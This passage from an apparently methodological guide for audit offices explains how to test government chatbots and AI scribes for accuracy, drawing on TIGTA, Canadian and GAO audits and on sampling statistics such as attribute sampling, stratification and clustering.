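TIGTA took its reference answers from the IRS's own software, which asks staff a series of questions about the taxpayer and produces an answer. IRS staff have to use this software for such questions, so the agency had little basis to dispute TIGTA's grading. An office that audits a chatbot should find out whether the department has an eligibility calculator or a staff manual, and use it where it agrees with the law.

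The auditors received full assistance on 61 visits and got a wrong answer on 28 of them, or 46%. But 20 of the 28 wrong answers were to the question about the joint refund, and the other two questions produced four each. TIGTA doesn't report how often its auditors asked each question, so readers can't work out the error rate for each one. If the auditors had asked a different question in place of the one about the joint refund, the overall rate might have been far lower. A report on a chatbot should therefore give the result for every question as well as the total.

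The 46% also depends on what TIGTA counted as assistance. On 19 other visits, staff gave an incomplete or inaccurate answer in a brief conversation, often at the front desk, and TIGTA classified these as visits without full assistance. If it had counted them as wrong answers, the rate would have been 47 out of 80, or 59%. Both rates are defensible, but auditors should decide how to count such answers before they see the results. They should do the same for cases where a chatbot refers the user to a telephone line.

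On the remaining 11 visits, the auditors could not ask any questions because security guards turned them away (nine visits) or the center was unexpectedly closed (two visits). A chatbot can also be unavailable, and an auditor who keeps retrying without recording the failures will miss this problem.

TIGTA chose centers near its own auditors and acknowledges that it can't project the results to all centers. The words "Limited Testing" in the title are a good example for other offices, because news stories tend to leave out the qualifications when they repeat a percentage.

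The auditors could also explain some of what went wrong, because they watched staff answer questions without using the software. They then compared their visits with the IRS's appointment records. In 17 of the 19 brief conversations, staff told the auditor to make an appointment, but the records showed one available within an hour of the auditor's arrival.

Auditors could combine a chatbot test with internal records. If they note the exact time of each question, they can later ask the department for the matching log entries and see which passages the software retrieved, which would help explain any wrong answers. They should ask for the logs only after the test, because an earlier request would alert the department to it.

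Undercover tests do much less harm when they target a chatbot instead of people. The 150 calls to Canada's general lines took up about 43 hours of agents' time while real callers were waiting half an hour. A few hundred extra questions to a chatbot delay nobody, and the auditors don't have to deceive an employee who might then get into trouble. They should still keep to general questions, since a false application or another person's details could end up in a real record. GAO published covert tests of four public AI platforms in November 2026, which gives audit offices a precedent for testing language models undercover.

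### A new chatbot without a published test

Canada's tax agency was already running a generative chatbot when the auditors reported on Charlie, its scripted one. The generative chatbot launched as a beta version in March 2025, covering charities, personal income tax and access to online accounts, according to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*. The agency's briefing papers say it answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August. The auditors' published results cover only Charlie, although their audit period ran to the end of June.

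In November 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency expanded the new chatbot. The agency had promised in briefing papers that the chatbot would draw on more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000. It says the chatbot can now answer more complex questions from businesses, the subject Hogan had singled out as a weakness of Charlie. The agency has also encouraged people to try the chatbot and its other online services before they phone.

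The only published accuracy figure for this chatbot comes from the agency. According to Nardi, it told Parliament that tests before release suggested a rate of "approximately 90%". His article gives no details of how many questions the agency asked, who marked the answers or what counted as accurate. No audit office appears to have published a test of the chatbot since. Auditors should treat the 90% figure as they would a supplier's claim and ask the agency for the test file.

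The agency added that it couldn't determine precisely how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but an estimate is enough. If the true rate is around 90%, a random sample of 400 questions would estimate it to within about three percentage points. A more serious obstacle is that the agency's help page tells users their chat history is not stored, apart from some temporary retention, so an auditor should find out whether there are any transcripts to review. If there aren't, asking test questions may be the only way to measure the chatbot's accuracy.

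The same page warns that answers may not be fully accurate and that people use them at their own risk. Auditors can apply a stricter standard. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises complete, accurate, clear and timely information, and the auditors used it as a source of criteria for the phone calls. The agency can cancel penalties that resulted from its own incorrect information, but a taxpayer who relied on the chatbot might have no proof unless they had saved the reply.

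Another federal chatbot, AI Answers, has a more detailed record. It is a generative chatbot that answers questions about the whole federal government, including taxes. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested it in three trials between June 2025 and January 2026, in which specialists from the office and other departments marked the answers to a share of the public's questions. The office reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7%. These are the operator's own results, and no auditor has publicly re-examined them, but they suggest that the tax agency's 90% is at least plausible.

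They also show why an auditor should ask what "accurate" means. In the second trial, 5% of the marked answers contained errors, but only 80.5% were fully correct and useful, so roughly one in seven must have been free of errors but unsatisfactory in some other way. If answers had to be both complete and accurate, the chatbot's score might be closer to 80% than 95%.

In its account of the first trial, the office says that experts evaluated 800 of the 1,763 questions people asked, which would be 45%. It later gives the share as 13%, or about 230 questions. The discrepancy may be a simple slip, but an auditor would want to resolve it because the precision of the 94% depends on how many questions the experts evaluated.

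A proper test of the tax agency's new chatbot would not take long. At two minutes to ask a question and save the reply, Hogan's auditors could ask it 300 questions in ten hours, though marking the replies would take longer. By comparison, they spent about 125 hours on calls to the general lines, an average of 50 minutes per call, most of it waiting. They could start with the six questions they asked Charlie, if they still have them, and publish every reply this time.

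## Sampling real conversations and notes

Auditors who write their own test questions can find faults only in subjects they think to ask about. Records of real use show what people ask, how they word it, what they say when the first reply doesn't help and sometimes what they do next. A random sample of these records also lets an audit office estimate how often a fault reaches the public, an estimate that Canada's six questions to Charlie could not provide.

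Audit offices in Canada and the United States have sampled such records for tax services. All the sampled conversations were with human staff, but an office could use the same methods on a generative chatbot.

### What test questions miss

The Government Digital Service, which operates GOV.UK Chat, has published some of the best figures on how people use a generative government chatbot. The chatbot answers questions using the British government's published guidance. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a pilot in which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Staff scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. If all the pairs came from those conversations, 665 of the questions (61%) were follow-ups.

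A follow-up such as "what if I was in hospital?" only makes sense with the earlier messages. Asking each question in a new session is sensible in a controlled test, but it won't show auditors how the chatbot handles follow-ups.

The staff also found that the chatbot couldn't confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, so some went unanswered. They changed the chatbot to ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions, and its operator puts its accuracy at 90%. If the 90% covers only the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

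People who join a pilot may ask questions out of curiosity, so auditors should prefer records from after the launch. The Government Digital Service says in *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) that it opened its chatbot to all users of the government's app in March 2026 without publicity, which let it observe how people used the service in real conditions.

### What the records have to contain

An auditor can learn little from a log that holds only the chatbot's replies. The table lists what a department or clinic should keep.

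| System | Record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Every message, in order | Whether something the person said earlier changes the right answer |
| Chatbot | Text of the passages retrieved | Whether the page, the search or the model caused an error |
| Chatbot | Model version and standing instructions | Whether errors began after a change |
| Chatbot | Date and time | Which rules applied that day |
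| Chatbot | Refusals, referrals and how the conversation ended | Who left without an answer |
| AI scribe | Audio | What the patient and doctor said, including anything the note omits |
| AI scribe | Transcript | Whether an error began in speech recognition |
| AI scribe | Draft note | What the software got wrong |
| AI scribe | Signed note | Which errors the doctor missed |
| AI scribe | Product version, and times of draft and signature | Whether an update caused errors, and the longest the doctor can have spent checking |

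GOV.UK Chat comes fairly close to this standard. The technical record *GOV.UK Chat*, which the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025, gives the exact version of the language model then in use. The system stores questions, answers and details of each model response for 12 months. It searches a collection of about 100,000 pages that changes daily, so an auditor following a link in the log could find a page that someone has since corrected. Storing the retrieved passages is safer than storing only links. The operator also needs the passages for its own checks, because one of the six quality criteria in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is that replies strictly follow the retrieved content.

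For an AI scribe, the audio matters most. An auditor who has only the draft and the signed note can see what the doctor changed, but not what both the software and the doctor missed. The clinic also has to know which notes came from a scribe. AI-written notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs carried no label, so nobody could have drawn a sample of them.

Auditors can check a chatbot's log with their own test questions. If they asked 300 questions at known times, they can look for all 300 in the log and compare the wording with their saved copies. Missing questions suggest that real conversations are missing too.

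### An employee with 603 chats

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026), an audit of the IRS's chat services, shows why such checks are necessary. It covers the service for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. These users start with an automated chatbot and can then ask to chat with an employee. The auditors examined controls and statistics, read transcripts of the live chats and tested the chatbot themselves.

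In the statistical reports for February 2023 to December 2024, one employee appeared to be handling 603 live chats at once, although the software allowed only three. IRS managers agreed that the figure was wrong, and their IT staff suspected that employees were leaving finished chats open, which made the chats look longer and more numerous than they were. By December 2025, the IRS and its supplier still hadn't established the cause.

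The reports also contained 635,684 codes for how chats had ended, but only 613,056 chats. Employees had entered no code for some chats and several for others. An auditor can find such problems in an afternoon by looking for impossible values and comparing totals that should match.

The auditors then chose 40 employees whose records suggested simultaneous chats, using the range of values that seemed most reliable, and read their transcripts. They confirmed that 24 of the 40 (60%) had handled several chats at once. Twelve of those 24 had done so while chatting with at least one taxpayer who had verified their identity, which creates a risk of sending one person's tax details to another.

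The result doesn't show that 60% of all employees did this, because the auditors picked people whose records already suggested it. TIGTA says the result can't be projected. The sample is more useful as a check on the statistics, which the transcripts did not confirm for 16 of the 40 employees.

The auditors read the transcripts to see whether chats overlapped, but they did not report how many of the employees' answers were right.

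The automated chatbot gave preprogrammed replies on set topics, and IRS officials said it did not use generative AI. In March 2025, the auditors followed 206 routes through its menus, rather than sampling taxpayers' sessions with it, and found 29 replies that could be improved, such as one with a broken link and one that offered a form without instructions. They also typed 53 terms into its search box. For 44 of these (83%), the chatbot failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient reply, and in some cases it displayed programming code.

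So the auditors assessed the chatbot's replies, but they published no separate figure for false ones. They also don't explain how they chose the 53 terms. If taxpayers rarely type those words, the search box fails far less than 83% of the time. The terms people type most often would have made a better test, if the IRS had kept a record of them.

The IRS had no performance measures for its chat services and had not assessed their accuracy or their effect on its telephone lines. It still made live chat permanent in June 2025. The chatbot ended some sessions with two survey questions and thanked people for helping to improve the service, but officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. MeriTalk reports that the National Taxpayer Advocate cited IRS surveys in which 80% of taxpayers found chatbots unhelpful.

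TIGTA made nine recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them:

- check that the chat data are accurate and complete
- set performance measures
- correct the calculation of how long chats last
- require exactly one code for how each chat ended
- survey people after live chats and use the results
- let chatbot users write comments
- include live chats in employees' performance reviews
- write policies for managing the live chat service
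- repair the chatbot's links, replies and vocabulary, and give the Spanish version a search box

None of these explicitly calls for the IRS to report the share of answers that are correct. The performance measures could include that share, but the IRS has promised only to identify potential measures and then make recommendations.

### Real calls beside test calls

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada graded the answers given in real conversations. Besides making 167 calls itself, it drew a representative sample of 153 recorded calls to the tax agency, 51 each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. It reported results for general questions separately from those for questions about a caller's own account.

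| Subject | Auditors' own calls: accurate | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded general questions: complete | Recorded account questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 38% | 93% | 86% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 89% | 98% | 90% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 80% | 71% | 61% |

The 50% accuracy rate for general questions about individual taxes comes from very few calls. The auditors published only percentages, but if each call was either general or about an account, the four percentages for the 51 recorded calls about individual taxes are possible only with eight general calls and 43 account calls. Staff therefore answered accurately in four of the eight general calls, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 84%.

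Even so, chance probably doesn't fully explain why staff scored 50% on these calls and 17% on the auditors' own. With eight recorded calls and about 50 test calls, a gap this large would appear only 5% to 7% of the time if staff were equally good at both. Staff also did better on recorded general questions in the other two subjects.

The questions probably explain more. The auditors asked only about tax, whereas general enquiries from the public can include requests for another office's contact details, which are much easier to answer. If the auditors used only five different questions, one that staff nearly always got wrong could also have lowered the score a lot. The marking may also have been stricter, because auditors know every circumstance of a caller they invented but only what a real caller mentioned.

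The recordings give a better idea of what callers usually get than the test calls do. Including the account questions, staff were accurate in 44 of the 51 recorded calls about individual taxes (86%). A newspaper that quoted only the 17% would give readers a much worse impression of the phone line than most callers had.

With a chatbot, auditors can combine the two approaches by taking a random sample of real questions from the log and putting them to the current version. The results then describe the model in use, even if the supplier has replaced the one that produced the log. Auditors should replay the whole conversation up to each question, since the person may have mentioned something important earlier. But the chatbot's new replies will differ from the original ones, so a message like "no, the other one" may no longer fit, and the auditors may have to reword it or leave it out.

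### Checking the agency's own marking

The auditors also re-performed a representative sample of 51 of the tax agency's own evaluations of recorded calls. For individual taxes, the agency had rated 87% of the calls accurate and complete. The auditors found 84% accurate and 74% complete.

| Subject | Agency: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
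| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

These percentages fit 31 evaluated calls about individual taxes and ten about each of the other subjects. If so, the agency had passed 45 of the 51 calls, while the auditors judged 43 accurate but only 34 complete. At least 11 of the calls the agency passed were therefore incomplete.

The agency's evaluators seem to have been fairly good at noticing false statements but poor at noticing omissions, which are as easy to miss in a phone call as in a clinical note. There were also simple lapses. One evaluator marked a call as accurate after checking only one of the agent's answers, when the others were wrong. In another case an evaluator caught an error, but nobody called the taxpayer back to correct it.

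The agency had increased its evaluations from almost 20,000 to more than 132,000 in a year. That made its accuracy figure more precise, but if evaluators keep missing omissions, the figure will be too high however many calls they score.

The same could easily happen with chatbots, because a department can have a language model mark every conversation at little cost. GOV.UK Chat's developers use a language model as a judge alongside human experts. An auditor who receives a score based on a million automatically marked conversations should draw perhaps 50 at random and have a specialist mark them again, scoring accuracy and completeness separately. If the two sets of marks differ as much as they did in Canada, the score is much weaker evidence than the number of conversations suggests.

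### From 200 calls to a million

TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) shows how to project from a sample to everyone who used a service. Its auditors sampled 200 recorded calls between taxpayers and human staff from nearly 3.8 million calls on five telephone lines between February and May 2025. They divided the lines into two groups and took 100 calls from each. After listening to the calls, they judged 52 (26%) to be poor service.

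| Group | Recorded calls | Poor calls in sample of 100 | Projected poor calls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance Services | 1,397,233 | 18 | 251,502 | 107,420 to 521,679 |
| Accounts Management | 2,358,023 | 34 | 801,728 | 506,748 to 1,137,525 |

For each group, the auditors multiplied the share of poor calls by the number of recorded calls. For example, 18% of 1,397,233 calls is 251,502. The two groups total about 1.05 million poor calls, or 28% of all recorded calls. This is higher than the 26% in the sample because Accounts Management had a larger share of poor calls and supplied 63% of all calls but only half the sample.

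TIGTA gives no interval for the total. A standard approximation that weights each of the five lines by its number of calls gives a range of about 740,000 to 1.37 million. Adding the lower ends together and the upper ends together would make the range too wide, because both groups are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

That weighting also matters within the groups. Half of the Compliance Services sample came from a line with only 5% of the group's calls. Weighting the five lines properly lowers the estimate for Compliance Services to about 227,000 and raises the one for Accounts Management to about 827,000. These changes happen to almost cancel, so the total barely moves. A chatbot audit that took equal numbers of conversations about common and rare benefits would need the same correction, and its errors might not cancel.

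TIGTA describes the million as taxpayers, but the auditors sampled calls, so someone who phoned three times could be counted three times. "Poor" also covers several kinds of failure. The auditors found 22 calls that were dropped, disconnected or not transferred, 20 with long holds and seven with discourteous service. They found only 14 instances of inaccurate information, so at most 7% of the sampled calls contained any, and they concluded that staff were generally accurate. If a chatbot audit counted slow, unhelpful and false replies together, readers would probably mistake the combined figure for the rate of false replies.

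A projection also covers only the records from which the auditors drew the sample. A system error had left about 41,000 recordings out of the IRS's data over three days, but these were only 1% of the total and could hardly have changed the result. An auditor can check for missing chatbot conversations by comparing the number in the log with an independent count, such as the usage on the supplier's invoices.

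### Privacy and deleted audio

People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and immigration problems, so auditors should read no more conversations than they need. They can draw the sample from a list of conversation numbers and then have the department remove names from only those conversations. The auditors should choose the numbers themselves, so that officials can't leave out embarrassing conversations.

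Departments also have to tell users what happens to their messages. According to the privacy notice for the Government Digital Service's chatbot, *GOV.UK Chat*, the operator relies on users' consent, deletes conversations after 12 months and shares data when the law requires it. Conversations stay on the server for those 12 months even if people clear the history on their phone, so an auditor could still sample them.

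Some privacy protections leave gaps in the record. GOV.UK Chat rejects, and does not store, any question in which it detects an email address, phone number or card number. Someone who pastes in a letter from the tax office, including the office's phone number, and asks what it means gets no answer. Auditors won't find that question in the log, but they can see how the chatbot treats such people by pasting in an invented letter.

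Retention periods vary a lot. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Virtual Assistant and live chat* sets a two-year limit for live chats, while the IRS keeps its call recordings for only 60 days. Because performance audits take months, an audit office should first ask for a sample to be preserved.

Recordings from AI scribes are often deleted much sooner. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that clinics could delete the audio and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, and its suggested wording for doctors promises patients that this will happen. *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, from British Columbia's privacy commissioner (BC OIPC), tells organisations to delete voice recordings after transcription. OMA, which represents Ontario's doctors, sets a limit of 30 days. The law firm BLG (2026) explains that Canadian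 regulators consider recordings high-risk because they contain people's voices, pick up things nobody meant to record and make a data breach more harmful.

These are good reasons, but without the audio nobody can later check what a note left out. The English guidance lets clinics keep recordings for longer if they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. For example, a clinic with 2,000 consultations a month could keep one recording in 20, chosen at random. A second clinician would compare each recording with the draft and the signed note, which at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours a month. The clinic could then delete the audio and keep the marks.

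The clinic would have to stop promising every patient that the recording would be deleted straight away. Some patients would then object to the scribe, and their consultations might be the most sensitive ones. Doctors shouldn't know which consultations are in the sample, since they might check those notes more carefully. Auditors who want to mark the notes themselves would have to arrange it in advance, because they can't ask for the audio a year later.

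### People who gave up

The people a service fails most badly may not appear in its records. In the IRS's chat service, 136,838 people left before reaching an employee in 2023 and 2024, with the yearly number rising from 33,781 to 103,057. The IRS did not include them when it assessed performance. According to its figures, which are unreliable, 58% of chats that reached an employee were resolved, compared with 46% of all chats started.

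Canada's sample of 153 recorded calls has a bigger gap because it can't include people who failed to get through. Of more than 32 million calls to the tax agency in 2024–25, about 10 million reached an agent. Callers abandoned 7.6 million, and the agency sent 8.6 million to an automated service without offering an agent. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but its survey covered fewer than 2% of answered calls and also left out everyone who failed to get through.

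A chatbot responds at once, so fewer people should give up while waiting. But some will open the chat window and close it, or leave when the chatbot asks them to rephrase. A department can count these cases if its software records them, though the counts won't show why people left. Others will believe a wrong answer and leave satisfied, and the log won't show that anything went wrong.

Auditors can look for these people by starting from outcomes rather than conversations. In the housing benefit example, the department has a list of everyone whose application it refused for being late. The auditors could contact 200 of them and ask where they got the deadline. Some won't remember, and people who never applied won't be on the list. But if 30 of the 200 say the chatbot told them the wrong date, the auditors will have found people whom a sample of 500 conversations could easily have missed.

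## How many cases to test and how to choose them

The number of cases auditors need depends on the claim, so they should decide what kind of claim they want to publish before they draw a sample. One saved wrong reply is enough to report that a chatbot gives some claimants the wrong deadline. To report that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a wrong deadline, auditors need about 300 randomly chosen conversations with no such error.

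| Claim | How to choose the cases | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| An error exists | Deliberately, where a fault seems likely | One error is enough |
| An error has a certain rate | At random from real use | 385 for a margin of five percentage points |
| An error is rarer than a tolerable rate | At random, with a fixed limit on errors | 299 without an error, for a tolerable rate of 1% |
| One group gets worse answers | The same questions in two versions, or a random sample from each group | 200 pairs, or 200 to 430 per group |

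### Choosing by judgement or at random

Auditors who pick cases because they expect trouble are using what the NAO's *A Practical Guide to Sampling* (2001) calls judgement sampling. The guide recommends it for case studies and warns that auditors can't extrapolate the results to the whole population. The six questions Canada's auditors asked Charlie were a judgement sample.

Judgement sampling is still by far the easiest way to show that an error exists. In the housing benefit example, the chatbot gave the wrong deadline in 22 of 40 replies to questions that mentioned a hospital stay. At that rate, an auditor who asks four such questions has a 96% chance of seeing the error. But only two of the 500 real conversations contained the error, so an auditor would have to read 748 random conversations for a 95% chance of finding it.

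The choice of questions matters more than their number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much one test result should change someone's belief that an AI system is unsafe, which depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe system would behave in the test. A question is very informative if a faulty chatbot fails it 90% of the time and a sound one fails it 10% of the time, but it can't help auditors distinguish the two if both fail it 90% of the time.

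GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published jointly with the federal inspectors general, tells auditors to record what kind of selection they made. A statistical sample represents the population, so auditors can project the results to it. A nonstatistical sample should also represent the population, but auditors can't project from it. With a nonstatistical selection, they can draw conclusions only about the items they tested. Auditors of a chatbot could label every percentage they publish with one of these three terms.

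### Attribute sampling

Attribute sampling is a standard way for financial auditors to show that errors are rare enough. They count each sampled item as right or wrong, regardless of how much money it involves. For example, they might check whether a manager approved each payment.

To use the method on a chatbot, auditors first define an error, such as a reply that omits something its reference answer requires. They then define the population, perhaps every conversation from April to June, and check that the log is complete. Next they set the tolerable error rate, which is the rate they want assurance that the true rate does not exceed. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, defines the equivalent rate for financial controls this way. Finally, they choose a confidence level, estimate how many errors to expect and draw the sample at random.

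GAO's manual gives the sample sizes below for a tolerable rate of 5% at 90% confidence. The last column, added for this report, shows how a fairly good chatbot would do.

| Sample size | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 40% |
| 78 | 1 | 54% |
| 105 | 2 | 65% |
| 132 | 3 | 73% |
| 158 | 4 | 79% |

In every row, a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time has at most about a 10% chance of passing, so the public is about equally protected whichever row the auditor uses. The larger samples are fairer to the department, because with 45 cases a chatbot with an error rate well below the limit would fail more often than it passed. GAO recommends the smallest sample when the auditor expects no errors, which will seldom be realistic for a language model.

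GAO uses 90% confidence here partly because financial auditors usually have other evidence about the same controls. For legal compliance tests, its manual suggests 95% confidence if the audited body's own controls are ineffective, as they are in a department that has never tested its chatbot. Reaching 95% requires 58 cases without an error (strictly 59).

The manual also warns against enlarging a sample after a bad result. Suppose auditors find one error in 45 cases, add 33 more and pass the chatbot if the new cases contain no errors, because the table allows one error in 78. A chatbot with a true error rate of 5% would then pass 14% of the time instead of 10%. Auditors who might want a second batch should plan for it at the start and set a stricter limit on errors.

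Under GAO's manual, auditors count an item as an error if they can't examine it or check it another way, so a department can't improve its results by losing its worst transcripts. If the sample includes a conversation that doesn't belong in the population, such as a test by the department's own staff, the auditors can replace it with another randomly chosen one.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that *n* random cases contain no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible error rate, by the usual 95% convention, is the one at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

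(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for samples of more than about 30 the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Random cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An AI scribe that wrote two perfect notes in Ontario's test could still make errors in most of its notes, even if the two recordings had been a random sample of consultations.

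Kaur credits this result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applied it to eight sets of questions that developers use to test AI safety. The sets were large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. For example, a system that does something harmful in 0.1% of cases would get through 520 prompts without causing harm 59% of the time. A system with half that rate would do so 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps an auditor distinguish between the two.

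To show that fewer than one in 10,000 notes written by an AI scribe contains a lethal dose, auditors would need to check about 30,000 notes and find no lethal doses, which is more than any audit office will check. Auditors would do better to write test consultations with easily confused doses and see whether the scribe records them correctly.

Auditors should also be careful with the usual textbook formula for a margin of error, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of cases. When a sample has no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the system may still make errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data and found that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which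 standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. For one error in 45 cases, the textbook formula gives a range of −2.1% to 6.5%, which includes impossible negative rates, while Wilson's gives 0.4% to 11.6%.

### Estimating how common an error is

For larger samples the textbook formula works well enough for planning. Turned around, it gives the number of cases needed for a margin of *d*:

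*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

The required sample is largest when the error rate is 50%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there. At that rate, a margin of error of five percentage points requires 385 cases. (NAO's table lists 384 because it rounds down.) If auditors expect an error rate near 10%, they need about 139 cases for the same margin.

A margin of five points is too wide for a service that is usually right. If the true error rate is 3%, auditors who report "3%, plus or minus five points" haven't told the department whether it has a problem. Narrowing the margin to one point at that rate takes 1,118 cases, and marking that many would probably use up a small team's whole budget.

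### Making room for urgent conversations

A simple random sample contains few of the conversations that matter most. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's 100,000 conversations are routine, 9% concern eligibility and 1% are urgent, such as those with people about to lose their home. Auditors can draw a separate random sample from each of these groups, called strata.

| Stratum | Conversations | True error rate | Proportional sample of 300 | Equal split | Compromise |
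|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 2% | 270 | 100 | 200 |
| Eligibility | 9,000 | 10% | 27 | 100 | 50 |
| Urgent | 1,000 | 20% | 3 | 100 | 50 |
| Margin for the overall rate | | | ±1.9 points | ±2.5 points | ±1.9 points |

A proportional sample has only three urgent conversations, and there is a 51% chance that all three are free of errors. The auditors could easily miss that the chatbot fails a fifth of the people with urgent problems. An equal split gives them 100 urgent conversations, in which they would find about 20 errors.

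Auditors must then weight the results, as TIGTA did with its two groups of phone calls. The equal split would contain about 32 errors in 300 conversations, or 10.7%, but that figure describes only the sample. For the whole service, they multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of conversations:

0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 20% = 2.9%.

The equal split makes the overall rate less precise because it takes only a third of the sample from 90% of the conversations. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured this effect on a language model's answers to thousands of exam questions, sorted by the model's stated confidence into strata of very uneven size. With 200 marked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points under an equal split and 2.5 under a proportional one.

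The compromise in the table avoids most of this loss. It has 50 urgent conversations instead of three, yet its overall margin is almost the same as the proportional sample's. Auditors won't know the true error rates beforehand, but a rough guess is enough to choose a sensible split.

The auditors have to sort the conversations into strata before anyone marks them. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) does this for student essays using scores from a cheap language model, which cost $4.51 for 25,996 essays. A model could likewise label each conversation as routine, eligibility or urgent, if the department's privacy rules allow it. Sorting mistakes don't bias the overall rate if the auditors sample at random within each stratum and weight each stratum by its actual size. But the rate for the urgent stratum describes only the conversations that the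 model labelled as urgent, which may not include all the urgent ones.

Keyword searches need more care because if auditors search the log for "hospital" and add the results to a random sample, the combined error rate doesn't describe any real group of users. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test based on long-running real conversations, had only 40 messages in its proportional sample that depended on something from an earlier conversation, so it collected 364 more. It used the extra messages for comparisons but calculated every rate for ordinary use from the proportional sample alone.

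Since marking takes most of the time, auditors may also want to have a language model mark thousands of replies and use a smaller set of human marks to correct for its mistakes. Choi and colleagues compared this with marking a random sample by hand. Even under ideal conditions, the AI marker reduced the number of human marks needed in only six of 56 pairings of a tested model with an AI marker, none of them on questions with images. Some of the AI markers accepted too many wrong answers. One agreed with the answer key 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human marks as not using it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that stratifying saves the most human reviews when the AI marker is reliable on some kinds of material and unreliable on others, because people can concentrate on the material it marks unreliably.

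### Repeated and related questions

All these calculations assume that each case provides new information. An auditor who asks 100 questions five times each has 500 answers, but if the chatbot gets a question right once, it will probably get it right again. Statisticians call such a group of related answers a cluster and measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if repeated answers are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if every repeat gets the same mark. With *m* answers per cluster, the design effect is

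1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

To find the equivalent number of independent answers, divide the total number of answers by the design effect. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect for five answers per question is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so 500 answers to 100 questions are equivalent to about 147 independent answers. If all 500 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 2%, rather than the 0.6% obtained by treating them as independent. Repeating the same 100 questions more times could not raise the equivalent number above about 167 (100/0.6), whereas asking 500 different questions once each would provide 500 independent answers.

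A ρ of 0.6 is a reasonable assumption. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 language models, five times each, and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the typical model, unlimited repetition could have narrowed the interval by only 14%. The models ran with fairly little randomness, so repeats might add more for a chatbot whose replies vary more.

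Repeating questions is more useful when the list of questions is complete. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. If a benefit has 40 deadlines in law and the auditors ask about every one, they aren't generalising to other deadlines. The only uncertainty is whether the chatbot would answer differently next time, and asking each question several times reduces that uncertainty.

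Running each question more than once also helps when auditors want to tell a department which questions its chatbot gets wrong. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small language model refused harmful requests, running each request 20 times. A single run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time, and three runs raised this to 95%.

Audit offices have long repeated questions when testing human staff. For GAO's *Medicare* (2004), auditors called the telephone help line of the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people 420 times, asking each of six questions 70 times. They got accurate answers in 61% of calls, wrong ones in 29% and none in the rest. One question, about who qualified for a $600 credit, produced 55 wrong answers in 70 calls, nearly half of the total. Without that question, about 19% of calls would have produced wrong answers.

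So few questions are weak evidence about the other questions people ask. Even if ρ were only 0.2, the design effect would be 14.8, and the 420 calls would give about as much information as 28 calls that each asked a different question. GAO partly made up for this by choosing its questions from the line's most common topics, and it reported the results for each question separately. In another audit that year, GAO asked call centres for health care providers four questions 75 times each, and only 4% of the 300 answers were correct and complete. That rate is so low that, even allowing for clustering, there is little doubt that the call centres handled those four questions badly.

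Clusters also arise in samples of real use. Suppose auditors mark 15 notes from each of 20 doctors who use an AI scribe. Some doctors speak clearly or check their drafts carefully, so notes from the same doctor resemble each other. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 notes give only as much information as 125 independent notes. Five notes from each of 60 doctors would give as much as about 214.

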